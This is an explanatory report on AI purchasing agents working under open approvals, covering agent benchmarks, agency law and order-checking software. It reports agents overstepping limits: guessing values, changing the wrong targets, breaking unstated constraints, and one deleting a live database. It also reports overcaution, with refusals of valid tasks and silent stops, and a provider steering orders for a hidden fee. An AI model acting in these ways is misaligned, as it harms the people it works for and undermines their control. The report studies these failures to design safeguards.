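6. If nobody answers in time, take only a step that the approver can undo at little cost, such as holding the goods, and report it immediately. Otherwise, wait.

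The fourth step avoids the most questions, because people can often agree that a particular choice satisfies an instruction even when they can't say exactly what the instruction means.

### The warranties and "about $6,000"

The warranties fail at the second step. The approval doesn't mention them, and the company can buy and use the laptops without them. Buying them would be easier to defend if the agent knew that the company had bought a warranty with every laptop for the past three years. A reasonable buyer might then think that "order laptops" meant the usual package. Without such a history, the agent should order the laptops alone. It can mention in its report that warranties are available for $180 each, so the manager can add them if the supplier allows it.

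"About $6,000" passes the second step because the approval plainly covers spending money on laptops. It is unclear how much the agent may spend and whether the figure includes tax and extras. The table compares the laptops alone at $5,750, the same laptops with a 10 percent sales tax, and the agent's actual order.

| Possible meaning of "about $6,000" | $5,750 | $6,325 with tax | $6,650 with warranties |
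|---|---|---|---|
| No more than $6,000 in total | Fits | Too high | Too high |
| Within 5 percent of $6,000 in total | Fits | Too high by $25 | Too high |
| Within 10 percent of $6,000 in total | Fits | Fits | Too high by $50 |
| $6,000 for the laptops, with tax and extras on top | Fits | Fits | Fits |

If no tax is due, $5,750 fits every reading, so the agent doesn't need to work out what "about" means. The $6,650 order fits only the last reading, which leaves the cost of the warranties out of the $6,000 but doesn't authorize buying them.

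The taxed order is a closer case. The agent should first check whether the company's budgets normally include tax and whether the manager has set a firm maximum elsewhere. If it finds no answer, it could look for a suitable laptop priced at about $1,090 or less before tax, which would keep the total under $6,000. If there isn't one, it should tell the manager that the five laptops cost $6,325 including tax, $325 over the figure in the approval, and ask whether to place the order.

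## How AI agents handle missing details in tests

The procedure for reading an unclear approval helps only if the agent notices that something is unclear. An agent that has already filled in New York won't ask about it. In 2026 several research groups tested this by giving agents incomplete or ambiguous requests and recording whether they acted, asked or stopped. The results depended heavily on what was missing. Agents asked most often when they could see two or more things that fit the request, and much less often when nobody had told them what they were allowed to do.

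### Missing facts and missing permission

An agent buying laptops may not know whether the office uses British or American keyboards. It can find this missing fact in the last order or by asking anyone in the office who knows. For the $180 warranty, the agent lacks permission, so more research won't help. It needs a decision from the manager or a company rule that already covers the case.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to test whether models distinguish missing facts from missing permission. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), request a missing fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?"), or refuse. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, completed every scenario five times.

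In a follow-up, the models had to carry out some of the tasks, and whenever a model ended with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then took the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions. The same reply worked for only 75 percent of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, 65 percent of those that offered an alternative, and 33 percent of those about timing. These failures are hardly the models' fault, since "yes" doesn't tell a model, for example, whether to act today or on Monday.

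An approval screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons has the same weakness. The manager can use it to decide whether the agent may buy a warranty, but needs a list of layouts or a text box to specify which keyboards to buy.

### Agents ask less when they act

In most of his scenarios, Pochampally showed the model a proposed action and asked what to do about it. For a follow-up, he turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, where the model had to work out the action itself and could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40 percent to 6.7 percent.

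The two tests differed in several ways, including the response format and whether anyone mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. But a company that tests its purchasing agent by showing it sample orders and asking "should you place this?" will probably overestimate how often the agent checks with anyone.

Scores from the judging format can also be misleading. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and the models matched their majority label 51 to 73 percent of the time. Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on a few words and phrases that suggest risk or missing information. The rule matched the students' label 69 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models.

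The rule did much worse on the benchmark's 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. The rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 percent), while the models responded to the difference in 46 to 71 percent of the 48.

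The models were strictest about actions nobody had requested. In one pair, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to review the calendar for conflicts, and in both cases the agent proposes to move the meeting. Removing the request lowered the models' rate of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students were less strict, and most of them would still have let the agent act in 8 of the 12 cases without a request. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and making it visible to others had almost no effect. However, 13 of the 24 pairs about costs and reversibility also changed something else.

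Most of these models would probably not go ahead with a proposal to buy five warranties nobody had asked for. The real case is harder because the warranties came with a purchase the manager did want, and no one stopped the agent to ask about them separately.

### Unclear targets and missing values

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run commands on computer systems in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or one that many people depend on. The system and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of each job. A program compared the system before and after each run to identify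 what the agent had changed.

The agents ran without confirmation prompts. They used five combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

Agents acted in 70.9 percent of runs when the instruction named the target exactly, and in 59.5 percent when it said something like "the old one" and several things fitted. Among the runs in which agents acted, the share with the right result and no unwanted changes fell from 67.9 percent with exact instructions to 8.6 percent with ambiguous ones. In 75.1 percent of the ambiguous runs where they acted, agents changed something other than the intended target. Vague wording about the action itself harmed results less, because an agent that knew the target could often infer what to do.

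Depending on the combination tested, agents acted on the wrong thing or did too much in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they took any action. Nearly all the instructions were unclear in some way, so agents should make these errors less often in ordinary work.

Agents acted about as often when the possible harm was greater, in 64 percent of runs on shared systems compared with 65.5 percent on contained ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask ("which of these three?"), whereas danger doesn't point to any missing fact. This explanation fits their data, since agents asked more as the target became vaguer but not as the stakes rose. But they didn't test it directly, and they compared only two levels of harm. If they are right, the agents looked for missing facts but overlooked the need for permission.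 A command that could shut down a shared system may need someone's consent even when every detail is known.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is complete and the other contains a reason to stop. In one group of pairs, the reason is a missing value, as in a request to send "the patient's record" that doesn't identify the patient. An agent gets credit only if it does the complete task and asks or refuses on the incomplete one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

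Seventeen models averaged about 51 percent on the missing-value pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 69.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash worst with 34.2 percent. When Gemini 3 Flash was asked for World Bank data with no year given, it used 2020 without mentioning the choice. It also picked an email and forwarded it when the sender's name was missing from the instruction, which read "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake by asking for a customer's account number when the order number was enough.

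Each group had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once, so differences of a few points mean little. Refusing earned as much credit as asking, so a high score doesn't show that an agent asks useful questions. Across all eight groups, agents held back without explaining why in 17.8 percent of the runs where they should have stopped. A manager whose agent did this would learn only when the new hires arrived that there were no laptops.

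### Records that the agent can't see

An agent may also have a value that looks complete but belongs to someone else. Zhao and colleagues, whose look-or-ask standard appeared earlier, gave agents 16 tasks, such as canceling a named customer's reservation, and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often 36 earlier agents and three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) went ahead with the irreversible action.

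| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count showing two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Earlier agents often ignored the count, even though most could report it correctly when asked. The newer models always opened the second record and then stopped. But when nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one, which is consistent with the proof mentioned earlier.

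A confident remark from the user could make the earlier agents either more or less careful. When a user asked them to delete a folder and a count showed one item in it, they acted in 67 percent of runs if the user made no claim about the contents, but in 28 percent if the user added "It is empty", apparently because the claim gave them something to check. When the request was about a reservation and the count showed two, adding "There is only one" raised the rate from 65 to 78 percent.

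Zhao and colleagues also tried this in a simulated shop from tau-bench, a common test of customer service agents. They added a second customer with the requester's name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth. Asking the user for more information helped only if the answer fitted just one of the two customers. Of the 14 changes the newer models made after raising a doubt about the account, ten followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one.

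With a search tool that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address, agents never changed the wrong account. They completed 66.5 percent of the tasks, about the same as when there was only one such customer. The simulated user was always honest and knew the address, which may not be true of real customers.

Tools that hide extra matches are fairly common. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 search tools. Among those from real agent software that limited their results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of these showed at least ten results, however, so if two customers matched, an agent would still see both.

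### Rules that nobody stated

A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing value because the agent can finish the job without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 office and computing tasks to make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which data source to use, and the constraints cover what the agent may open or change. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The table gives the results for the complete instructions and four of the six weaker versions.

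| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

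When the goal was missing, most agents didn't finish the task, and the user would soon have noticed. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule, and someone who looked only at the result wouldn't have noticed.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is an estimate. Huang and colleagues calculated it as:

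estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the average success rate of the same model and harness with complete instructions. A run with a question therefore gets F, an estimate of how it would have scored if the user had explained everything at the start. This is generous because a real answer might be incomplete or come after the agent had broken a rule.

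Even so, answers would have raised success by only about 3 points when the constraints were missing, compared with 24 points when the goal was missing. No run with missing constraints succeeded without an answer, so in the formula the whole gain has to come from runs in which the agent asked. If those runs would have succeeded about three-quarters of the time with complete instructions, agents asked in only about 4 percent of runs, so having someone always available to answer questions would offer little protection.

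The zero in the table exaggerates the problem, however. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version without constraints left out the ban on opening certain files and also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", yet the scoring counted opening that material as a violation. A human assistant would probably have opened it too and could reasonably have claimed authority to do so. The version with ambiguous constraints, where agents kept to the rules in 46.6 percent of runs, is a somewhat better guide, although it also described the forbidden files as relevant to the task.

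### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

The studies broadly agree that agents ask too little while carrying out a task, but asking more often does not always help. In DelegationBench, every model held back in at least 19 percent of the cases where most of the students would have acted.

Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check every request, never guess, and stop if anything was unclear. Across their full set of pairs, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1 to 62.9 percent. It lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, from 59.1 to 51.2 percent, because the model began to refuse many tasks it should have done. A company that adds "ask if in doubt" to its agent's instructions should therefore test the agent on ordinary orders.

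The studies give different answers on whether the model or the harness matters more. Ji and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 and 45 percent of runs in the two harnesses they tried, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2 percent. But Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 11 percent in another, where it tended to stop without asking. They suspect that OpenAI's harness made asking easier by giving the model a tool for it.

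In AM-Bench, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of one harness, NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. When Liu and colleagues moved four models to different harnesses, the scores shifted by up to 17 points but in no consistent direction. A test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how often it will ask in another, so the company has to test the combination it uses.

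Newer models do better in some respects, most clearly in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where they never acted when the search showed or counted a second record. No other study tested models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the others probably make current agents look worse than they are, especially the one by Ji and colleagues, which used small or older models.

More capable models aren't always better at stopping when they should. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, success on the complete tasks in AgentAbstain rose from 74 to 87 percent, while correct stopping fell from 70 to 61 percent. On the missing-value pairs alone, however, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5. In AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models led when the instructions were complete and came last when they weren't.

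### What to leave to the agent

Agents are much more reliable when they are given written rules. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, and they decided correctly whether to act or ask in 97 to 100 percent of cases. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were mostly simple and artificial, but the same models had been far less consistent when they had to infer what the user would allow. An explicit rule such as "Never add a warranty without asking" is therefore a better safeguard than relying on the agent to infer that it should ask.

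Software other than the agent should look for missing values by comparing the approval with the fields the purchasing tool requires, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest. It must do this before the agent fills in the form, because afterwards a guessed supplier looks the same as one the manager chose. Search tools should report how many records match, or ask for a detail that distinguishes them.

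When nobody has written a rule for a case, a program can still apply a default, such as the earlier limit to listed laptops. The approval shouldn't depend on the agent's judgment, but that judgment is a useful extra check for problems that neither the list nor the form covers, such as a delivery address at an office the company has closed.

### Staged tests and real instructions

All of these studies used requests that researchers had written or altered, often with help from a language model. They show how an agent responds to missing details, but not how often real managers leave details out. A request to "order the usual laptops" doesn't state the model, supplier or price, but it may still be enough if the agent can look up the last order. Most of the test tasks gave the agent no such history to look up.

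The researchers also decided in advance what the right response was. In an office the right response is often debatable, and even Pochampally's three students all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Many real agents also stop for confirmation before important actions, which the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests could not do. These stops may prevent some of the mistakes, but perhaps not many, since their paper cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests.

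Similar mistakes happen outside tests. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system of a company called PocketOS, deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the car rental businesses that relied on them.

A company can get more relevant evidence by testing its agent on its own records. It could take 20 past purchase approvals, remove one important detail from each, and run the agent on both versions in a copy of the purchasing system. If the agent asks about 15 of the 20 missing details and about none of the complete orders, the company will know roughly how reliably it tells incomplete orders from complete ones. The five details it missed would show which fields the software should check.

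## Choosing within the limits

Even an agent that notices every gap in an approval may have several permitted orders to choose from. Suppose the manager allows five listed laptops from Supplier A or Supplier B for up to $6,300, and this time doesn't mention returns. Supplier A quotes $5,900 and accepts returns for 14 days. Supplier B quotes $5,850 and accepts none. The manager doesn't know that Supplier B also pays the agent's provider $100 for every order. Software that checked only the limits would pass either order, so judging whether the agent chose properly requires another test.

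### Rationality

The least demanding standard comes from English cases on contractual discretion, where a contract lets one side decide something that affects both. For example, a lender may set the interest rate on a loan, or an employer may set the size of a bonus. According to *Controlling contractual discretions* (Foxton, 2018), courts read terms into such contracts that require whoever has the discretion to use it honestly and for a proper purpose, and not arbitrarily or irrationally.

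The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, disappeared at sea in 2009. His contract denied his family death benefits if, in his employer's opinion, his wilful act had caused his death. A BP team studying how to improve the company's systems concluded that he had probably jumped overboard, and a manager accepted this conclusion without further inquiry.

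His widow won by three votes to two. The judges agreed that they should review BP's decision much as courts review decisions by public bodies, looking at how BP reached it as well as what it decided. The majority held that suicide is so improbable that BP needed strong evidence for it, and that the manager had not kept this in mind. The dissenters thought the evidence was strong enough.

An agent could fail this test by reusing a shortlist made for another purpose, such as choosing laptops for video editors, without checking that it suited the new hires. But an agent that compares the two quotes and decides to save $50 would pass, since a sensible buyer might do the same. Even a careless comparison might pass. Foxton doubts that a flaw in the process of setting an interest rate would matter if the rate itself was objectively reasonable. According to Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*,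 English courts have also been unenthusiastic about applying *Braganza* to commercial contracts.

Some contractual choices are absolute rights, which don't have to be exercised rationally. Foxton notes that a buyer's option to set the quantity, or a charterer's option to name the loading port, is probably an absolute right, because it completes the definition of what the parties agreed to do. Details left open in an approval look similar, but another sign of an absolute right is that the price already reflects it, and the office manager received no discount for leaving the supplier open.

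### Good faith and commercial reasonableness

American sales law is stricter. Under section 2-305(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a party who sets an open price must do so in good faith, and section 2-311(1) applies the same duty to other details. In the New York State Senate's text, whoever fills in those details must also stay "within limits set by commercial reasonableness". According to the official comment from the Hawaii State Legislature, this is meant to prevent surprise. A merchant must also observe the trade's reasonable standards of fair dealing, so a court can compare the merchant's choice with what others in the business do.

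*Shell Oil Company v. HRN, Inc*, a Texas Supreme Court decision, shows how much freedom this leaves. Several hundred service station operators had agreed to buy Shell gasoline at whatever dealer price was in effect. They argued that Shell kept the price high to drive them out of business and replace them with its own stations. The court ruled for Shell because Shell charged similar dealers the same price, and that price was within the range other refiners charged their dealers. Under this ruling, a good-faith price need not be the lowest available, and a bad motive alone doesn't make a reasonable price a breach. A federal appeals court had taken the opposite view of motive in *Mathis v. Exxon*, but the Texas court found that most courts disagreed.

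How someone makes the choice can still break the rule. In a Hawaii case, an asphalt seller raised its price without giving the notice that was customary on Oahu. The court held that the lack of notice fell short of the trade's standards, though the size of the increase was not in dispute. If laptop sellers normally accept returns, an agent that buys from one that doesn't might cause a similar surprise.

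### Loyalty and care

The law requires more of an agent. Under the American Law Institute's section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. Section 8.02 forbids taking a material benefit from an outsider in connection with the principal's business, and section 8.03 forbids dealing with the principal on behalf of the other side. Section 8.08 adds a duty to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, according to a summary by the study guide publisher Varsity Tutors.

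Loyalty requires the agent to look for the order that is best for the company, and care requires it to do so competently. The agent doesn't have to succeed. If it chooses Supplier A for good reasons and a cheaper offer appears the next day, it has done nothing wrong.

The rule on outside benefits is stricter. DeMott explains that a disloyal agent breaches its duty even if the principal gains, and can't defend itself by showing that the principal would have agreed if asked. If these defenses were allowed, agents would be tempted to act disloyally and hope that the result justified it.

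### Which standard fits an AI agent

Foxton argues that the English standard is lighter because the discretion exists wholly or partly for the benefit of the side that holds it. A lender sets interest rates to make money, and the service station operators accepted that Shell didn't have to price gasoline with their interests in mind. Courts that made these companies put the other side first would take away part of what the companies had bargained for.

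An agent buying laptops has made no such bargain. The manager let it choose the supplier only to get the company suitable computers. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law keeps people who act through agents from escaping the consequences of doing so. The company pays for the laptops and has to keep them even if they are unsuitable, so it should also get the benefit of the agent's choice. An order from Supplier B would leave the company with the risk while the provider collected $100. Loyalty is therefore the right standard for an AI agent.

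But courts might not impose such a duty. The law doesn't treat software as an agent, so any duty would have to fall on a company such as the provider, which might deny that it is an agent. DeMott describes a case about Priceline, whose customers named a price for a hotel room without choosing the hotel. Priceline accepted an offer only if it could supply a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. The court held that Priceline was not its customers' agent, partly because they had no control after making an offer and the transaction was almost instantaneous.

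An AI agent that turns a set of limits into an order within seconds looks rather like Priceline's service. But Priceline filled requests from its own inventory, and a manager can often give an AI agent new instructions while it waits for quotes. It's hard to predict whether these differences would matter to a court, so a company that wants loyalty should write it into its contract with the provider.

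### What each standard says about the two quotes

At Supplier B's price, each laptop costs $1,170. Suppose each of the five new hires has a 2 percent chance of withdrawing while Supplier A would still accept a return. On average, the company would be left with 0.1 unwanted laptops. The expected loss is $117 if an unwanted laptop is worthless, or about $59 if the company can sell it for half price. Both losses are more than the $50 saving, so Supplier A is slightly better. If the company keeps spare laptops for later hires, the right to return them is worth less and Supplier B may be better. The agent could probably learn from the company's records whether it keeps spares.

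An order from Supplier A based on this reasoning meets all three standards. Whether an order from Supplier B meets them depends on why the agent chose that supplier and whether the manager knew about the fee.

| How the agent came to choose Supplier B | Rationality | Good faith and commercial reasonableness | Loyalty and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found that the company reuses spare laptops, and the manager had agreed to the fee | Passes | Passes | Passes |
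| It sorted the quotes by price and never read the return terms | May fail, because it ignored a relevant fact | Probably passes if such terms are normal in the trade | Fails on care |
| It found that the company reuses spare laptops, but nobody disclosed the fee | Passes | Probably passes | Fails on loyalty |
| The provider had set it to prefer Supplier B because of the fee | May fail, if this is an improper purpose | Probably passes in Texas, but may fail under Mathis | Fails on loyalty |

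The fee should have been disclosed even though Supplier B was the better choice. A manager who knew about it might have looked harder at the missing right to return, or asked the provider to hand over the $100.

### The case for a weaker standard

Finding the best order takes more work than finding an acceptable one. The duty of care doesn't require an agent to compare forty shops for a $15 cable, because competent buyers don't do that. The company also pays for the search, so a loyal agent stops looking when a better offer is unlikely to be worth the extra effort.

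The manager may also have no settled preference between $50 and a right to return, which would leave the agent with no "best" order to find. Agents under powers of attorney face the same difficulty. Under a statute published by the Florida Senate, agents cooperating with those who make the principal's health care decisions must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as they actually know them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. An agent buying laptops can do the same. If the two orders still seem equally good, it can choose either, as long as it doesn't use the fee to decide.

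The results are also hard to audit. A reviewer can compare a price with the market, but may be unable to prove that one supplier was best or find out why a language model chose it. The court in Shell had a similar worry about judging prices by motive. It quoted a 1951 report on the drafting of the Code, which warned that if sellers had to justify their prices, every sales contract would become "a public utility rate case".

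This is a good reason not to reopen every choice that turned out to be second best. A reviewer could accept any order for which the agent recorded a sensible comparison made in the company's interest, which in practice is close to the Braganza test. But it does little to justify allowing undisclosed fees. The reviewer can enforce a ban on them by finding out whether the provider received money, without reconstructing the agent's reasoning. The company can require the provider to list the suppliers that pay it and to open the relevant accounts for inspection.

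### A provider that earns a commission

Section 8.02 refers to a benefit to the agent, but Supplier B's $100 goes to the provider. If the rule covered only money the software received, it would never apply to an AI agent. For this purpose, the company should treat the agent and its provider as one party.

The agent's log may not show that the fee influenced the choice. The provider could rank paying suppliers higher in the search results, or leave the others out before the model sees them. The model might then compare the offers it sees fairly. So the provider has to disclose the fee even if it never told the model about it.

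The provider could avoid the conflict by refusing the fee or passing it on to the company. With a $100 credit, Supplier B's laptops would cost $5,750, and the agent could weigh a $150 saving against having no right to return them.

The provider could also ask for consent, which must be specific and informed. "Supplier B pays us $100 for each laptop order" might cover later laptop orders, because section 8.06 allows consent to a type of transaction that the parties could expect in the ordinary course. "We may receive compensation from partners" probably wouldn't, because it doesn't identify the supplier or the amount. English law also requires an agent to make full disclosure before the principal can give informed consent (*FHR European Ventures LLP Ors v Cedar Capital Partners LLC*).

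Some legal rules are less strict. Under Hawaii's power of attorney law, an agent who acts carefully for the principal's best interest isn't liable solely because the agent also benefits. That rule is sensible for a daughter who repairs the house she shares with her mother, but less suitable for a provider that can choose whether to take money from suppliers and could collect it on thousands of orders.

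A provider might also compare itself to the car dealers in Hopcraft v Close Brothers, who received commission from lenders for arranging customers' loans. RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* (2025) reports that the dealers owed no fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty, when arranging the finance. But a dealer is openly selling the customer a car, whereas the purchasing agent's provider offers to buy for the company. Whayman (2026), in *The Motor Finance Litigation Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, finds that consumer credit legislation now fills the role that fiduciary law once had in such cases, but a company that pays for its laptops outright has no credit agreement for that legislation to cover.

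The provider's terms of service may matter more than any of these rules. DeMott shows that a principal and an agent can agree to exempt some of the agent's actions from the duty of loyalty, and that the agent may not have to disclose much to get this exemption. In one case, an auction house promised a bidder, without telling the painting's owners, that he could return the painting if an expert doubted who had painted it. The court allowed this because the owners' contract gave the house "sole discretion" to cancel sales in such circumstances. In another, a contract that let an auction house consult any expert overrode a coin collector's alleged instruction to avoid a particular one. A company should therefore check for terms that let the provider select suppliers at its sole discretion, because they could override both the duty of loyalty and the manager's instructions.

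A conflict can also arise without a fee, since two companies that use the same provider may both want the last five laptops. DeMott discusses a New York case about estate agents in which one agent acting for rival bidders needed consent from each, but separate agents at the same firm generally did not. By analogy, a single purchasing agent shouldn't negotiate for both companies without their consent, but separate copies of the agent could compete for the laptops if they shared no information.

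### Handing the choice to another agent

An agent might pass part of a purchase to another agent. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent. If the law applied directly to software, the second agent would owe the company the same loyalty as the first.

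California's more detailed rule, *Civil Code section 2349* (published by Public.Law), lets an agent delegate only if the act is purely mechanical, the agent can't do it but the subagent lawfully can, local usage allows it, or the principal has specially authorized it. The principal can also forbid delegation. The Illinois case *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857) explains why mechanical acts are different. Many tasks can be done equally well by anyone, and the ban on delegation matters only where a substitute might neglect or harm the principal's interest.

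Another program could therefore collect quotes or add up the tax, but choosing between $50 and a right to return takes judgment. If a supplier takes orders only through its own sales agent, the purchasing agent can order through that agent but shouldn't let it pick the laptops, because it works for the seller. The exception for local usage could become a problem if purchasing agents start routinely passing choices to one another, so a manager who objects to this should expressly forbid it, as in the sorted laptop order.

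Under Counsel Stack's *California § 2350*, an agent that employs a subagent without authority becomes the subagent's principal, and the original principal has no connection to the subagent. The company would then have to take its complaint about the choice of subagent to the first agent's provider.

Technical controls only partly prevent unauthorized delegation. AP2's open mandate names the first agent's key, so a second agent can't sign the order with its own key. But the second agent could choose Supplier B and send that choice back for the first agent to sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not the legal authority under which it acted. The paper also treats the chain of command among AI agents as an open question.

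If the manager does allow the first agent to delegate the choice, that agent should pass on the limits and the preferences behind them, and compare the result with at least one other offer. It also has to ask about fees, because its own provider might earn nothing from Supplier B while the second agent's provider collects the $100. In that case "we receive no commission" would be true but misleading, so any statement about commissions should cover every agent involved in the choice.

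## Checking and recording the completed action

The best time for a last check is after the agent has picked a supplier and filled a basket, but before the company has spent anything. A mistake found then takes a few minutes to fix, while the same mistake found a day later may mean returning five laptops. Ordinary software should run this check, not the agent, and it can also save what it checked in case somebody questions the order months later.

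### The last check

The software compares the finished order with the approval in four ways, and one failure should stop the order:

1. **Fixed values are unchanged.** The order is still for five laptops, delivered to the office.
2. **Open values are within their limits.** The model, supplier, total and return period all satisfy the limits the manager set.
3. **The approval is unexpired and unused.** Friday's deadline hasn't passed, and the agent hasn't already placed an order under the same approval.
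4. **The facts behind the approval are still true.** Five people are still due to start, and the supplier's quote is still valid.

The fourth comparison is the easiest to forget because it involves facts that don't appear in the order. If two of the new hires withdraw on Wednesday, an order for five laptops still passes the other three. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes software that publishes a makeup quiz only after confirming, just beforehand, that no student has attempted it and that nobody has already published it. The approval has to list the facts it depends on, because the software can't check an assumption that the manager never wrote down. The software also needs somewhere to look those facts up, such as the personnel system for start dates.

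The check is also useless if the agent can pay without it, for example because it has the company's card details. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only the checking software should hold the password or key that the final action needs. The paper leaves it to each company to enforce this separation, and notes that coding agents typically have access to their user's credentials.

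Limiting an approval to one use creates a problem when something fails halfway. Suppose the software marks the approval as used and sends the order, and then the connection drops. If it sends the order again, the company may get ten laptops, and if it gives up, the company may get none. Bindschaedler and colleagues' software attaches an identifier derived from the approval record to each attempt, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat. If the supplier's system doesn't support these identifiers, someone has to find out whether the first order arrived before trying again.

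### Digests and linked records

A digest is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a document's exact contents. In one common method, the digest is 64 characters long, whatever the length of the document. The same document always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two documents with the same digest.

To approve a finished order, the manager's device signs the order's digest. Just before paying, the software calculates the digest again from the order it is about to send. If anything in the order has changed, the digests don't match and the software stops the order. A digest can cover everything in the order, including the warranties and the delivery address, whereas the European payment code covers only the amount and the payee. The software has to write the order in a standard form before calculating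 the digest, because the same details in a different sequence would give a different digest.

An open approval needs two records, because the manager approves before the order exists. The first contains the limits and the manager's signature on a digest of them, which doesn't identify what the agent later buys. The second contains the finished order and a digest of the first record. AP2 requires every closed mandate to contain a digest of the open mandate it relies on.

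In a dispute, the company needs both the limits and the order to compare what the manager allowed with what the agent bought. Without the link between them, it would have to work out which of the month's approvals the agent was using.

Matching digests show only that the values are the same, not that they were good. Nobody can reconstruct an order from its digest, so the company also has to keep the order itself.

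### When the order changes

Prices and plans can change between the check and the purchase. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks which approvals still apply. It gives each value a version number and records which other values it depends on. If an airfare quote rises from $80 to $120, the payment based on the old quote is out of date, and its approval doesn't carry over. If the action's own values change, the software treats it as a new action that needs new authorization. Just before the action runs, the software confirms that everything it checked still has the same version, and uses up one permitted execution.

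If an order changes after a complete approval, it has to go back to the manager. An open approval allows changes within its limits because the manager has already approved every order that meets them. Suppose the agent prepares an order at $1,120 per laptop, which comes to $6,160 with a 10 percent tax. If the price rises to $1,140, the total is $6,270, and the agent must make a new second record and repeat the check but doesn't need to ask the manager. At $1,150, the total is $6,325, which is over the maximum, so the manager has to decide.

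Some consequences need their own approval even if every value is acceptable. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer uses a $500 nonrefundable certificate to pay a $348 fare and loses the remaining $152. Agreeing to the fare and the certificate doesn't mean agreeing to the loss. Losing the right to return the laptops was a similar consequence, because it came with the supplier and nobody approved it separately.

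Starting again after every change would be safe but would require many questions. Wang and colleagues tested this with cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action ran. The software could get only a limited number of answers in each case.

| What the software did with earlier approvals | Cases completed safely with 4 answers | With 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reused them without checking whether they were current | 25% | 25% |
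| Discarded them and started again | 25% | 75% |
| Kept the unaffected ones and asked only for what was missing | 91.7% | 100% |

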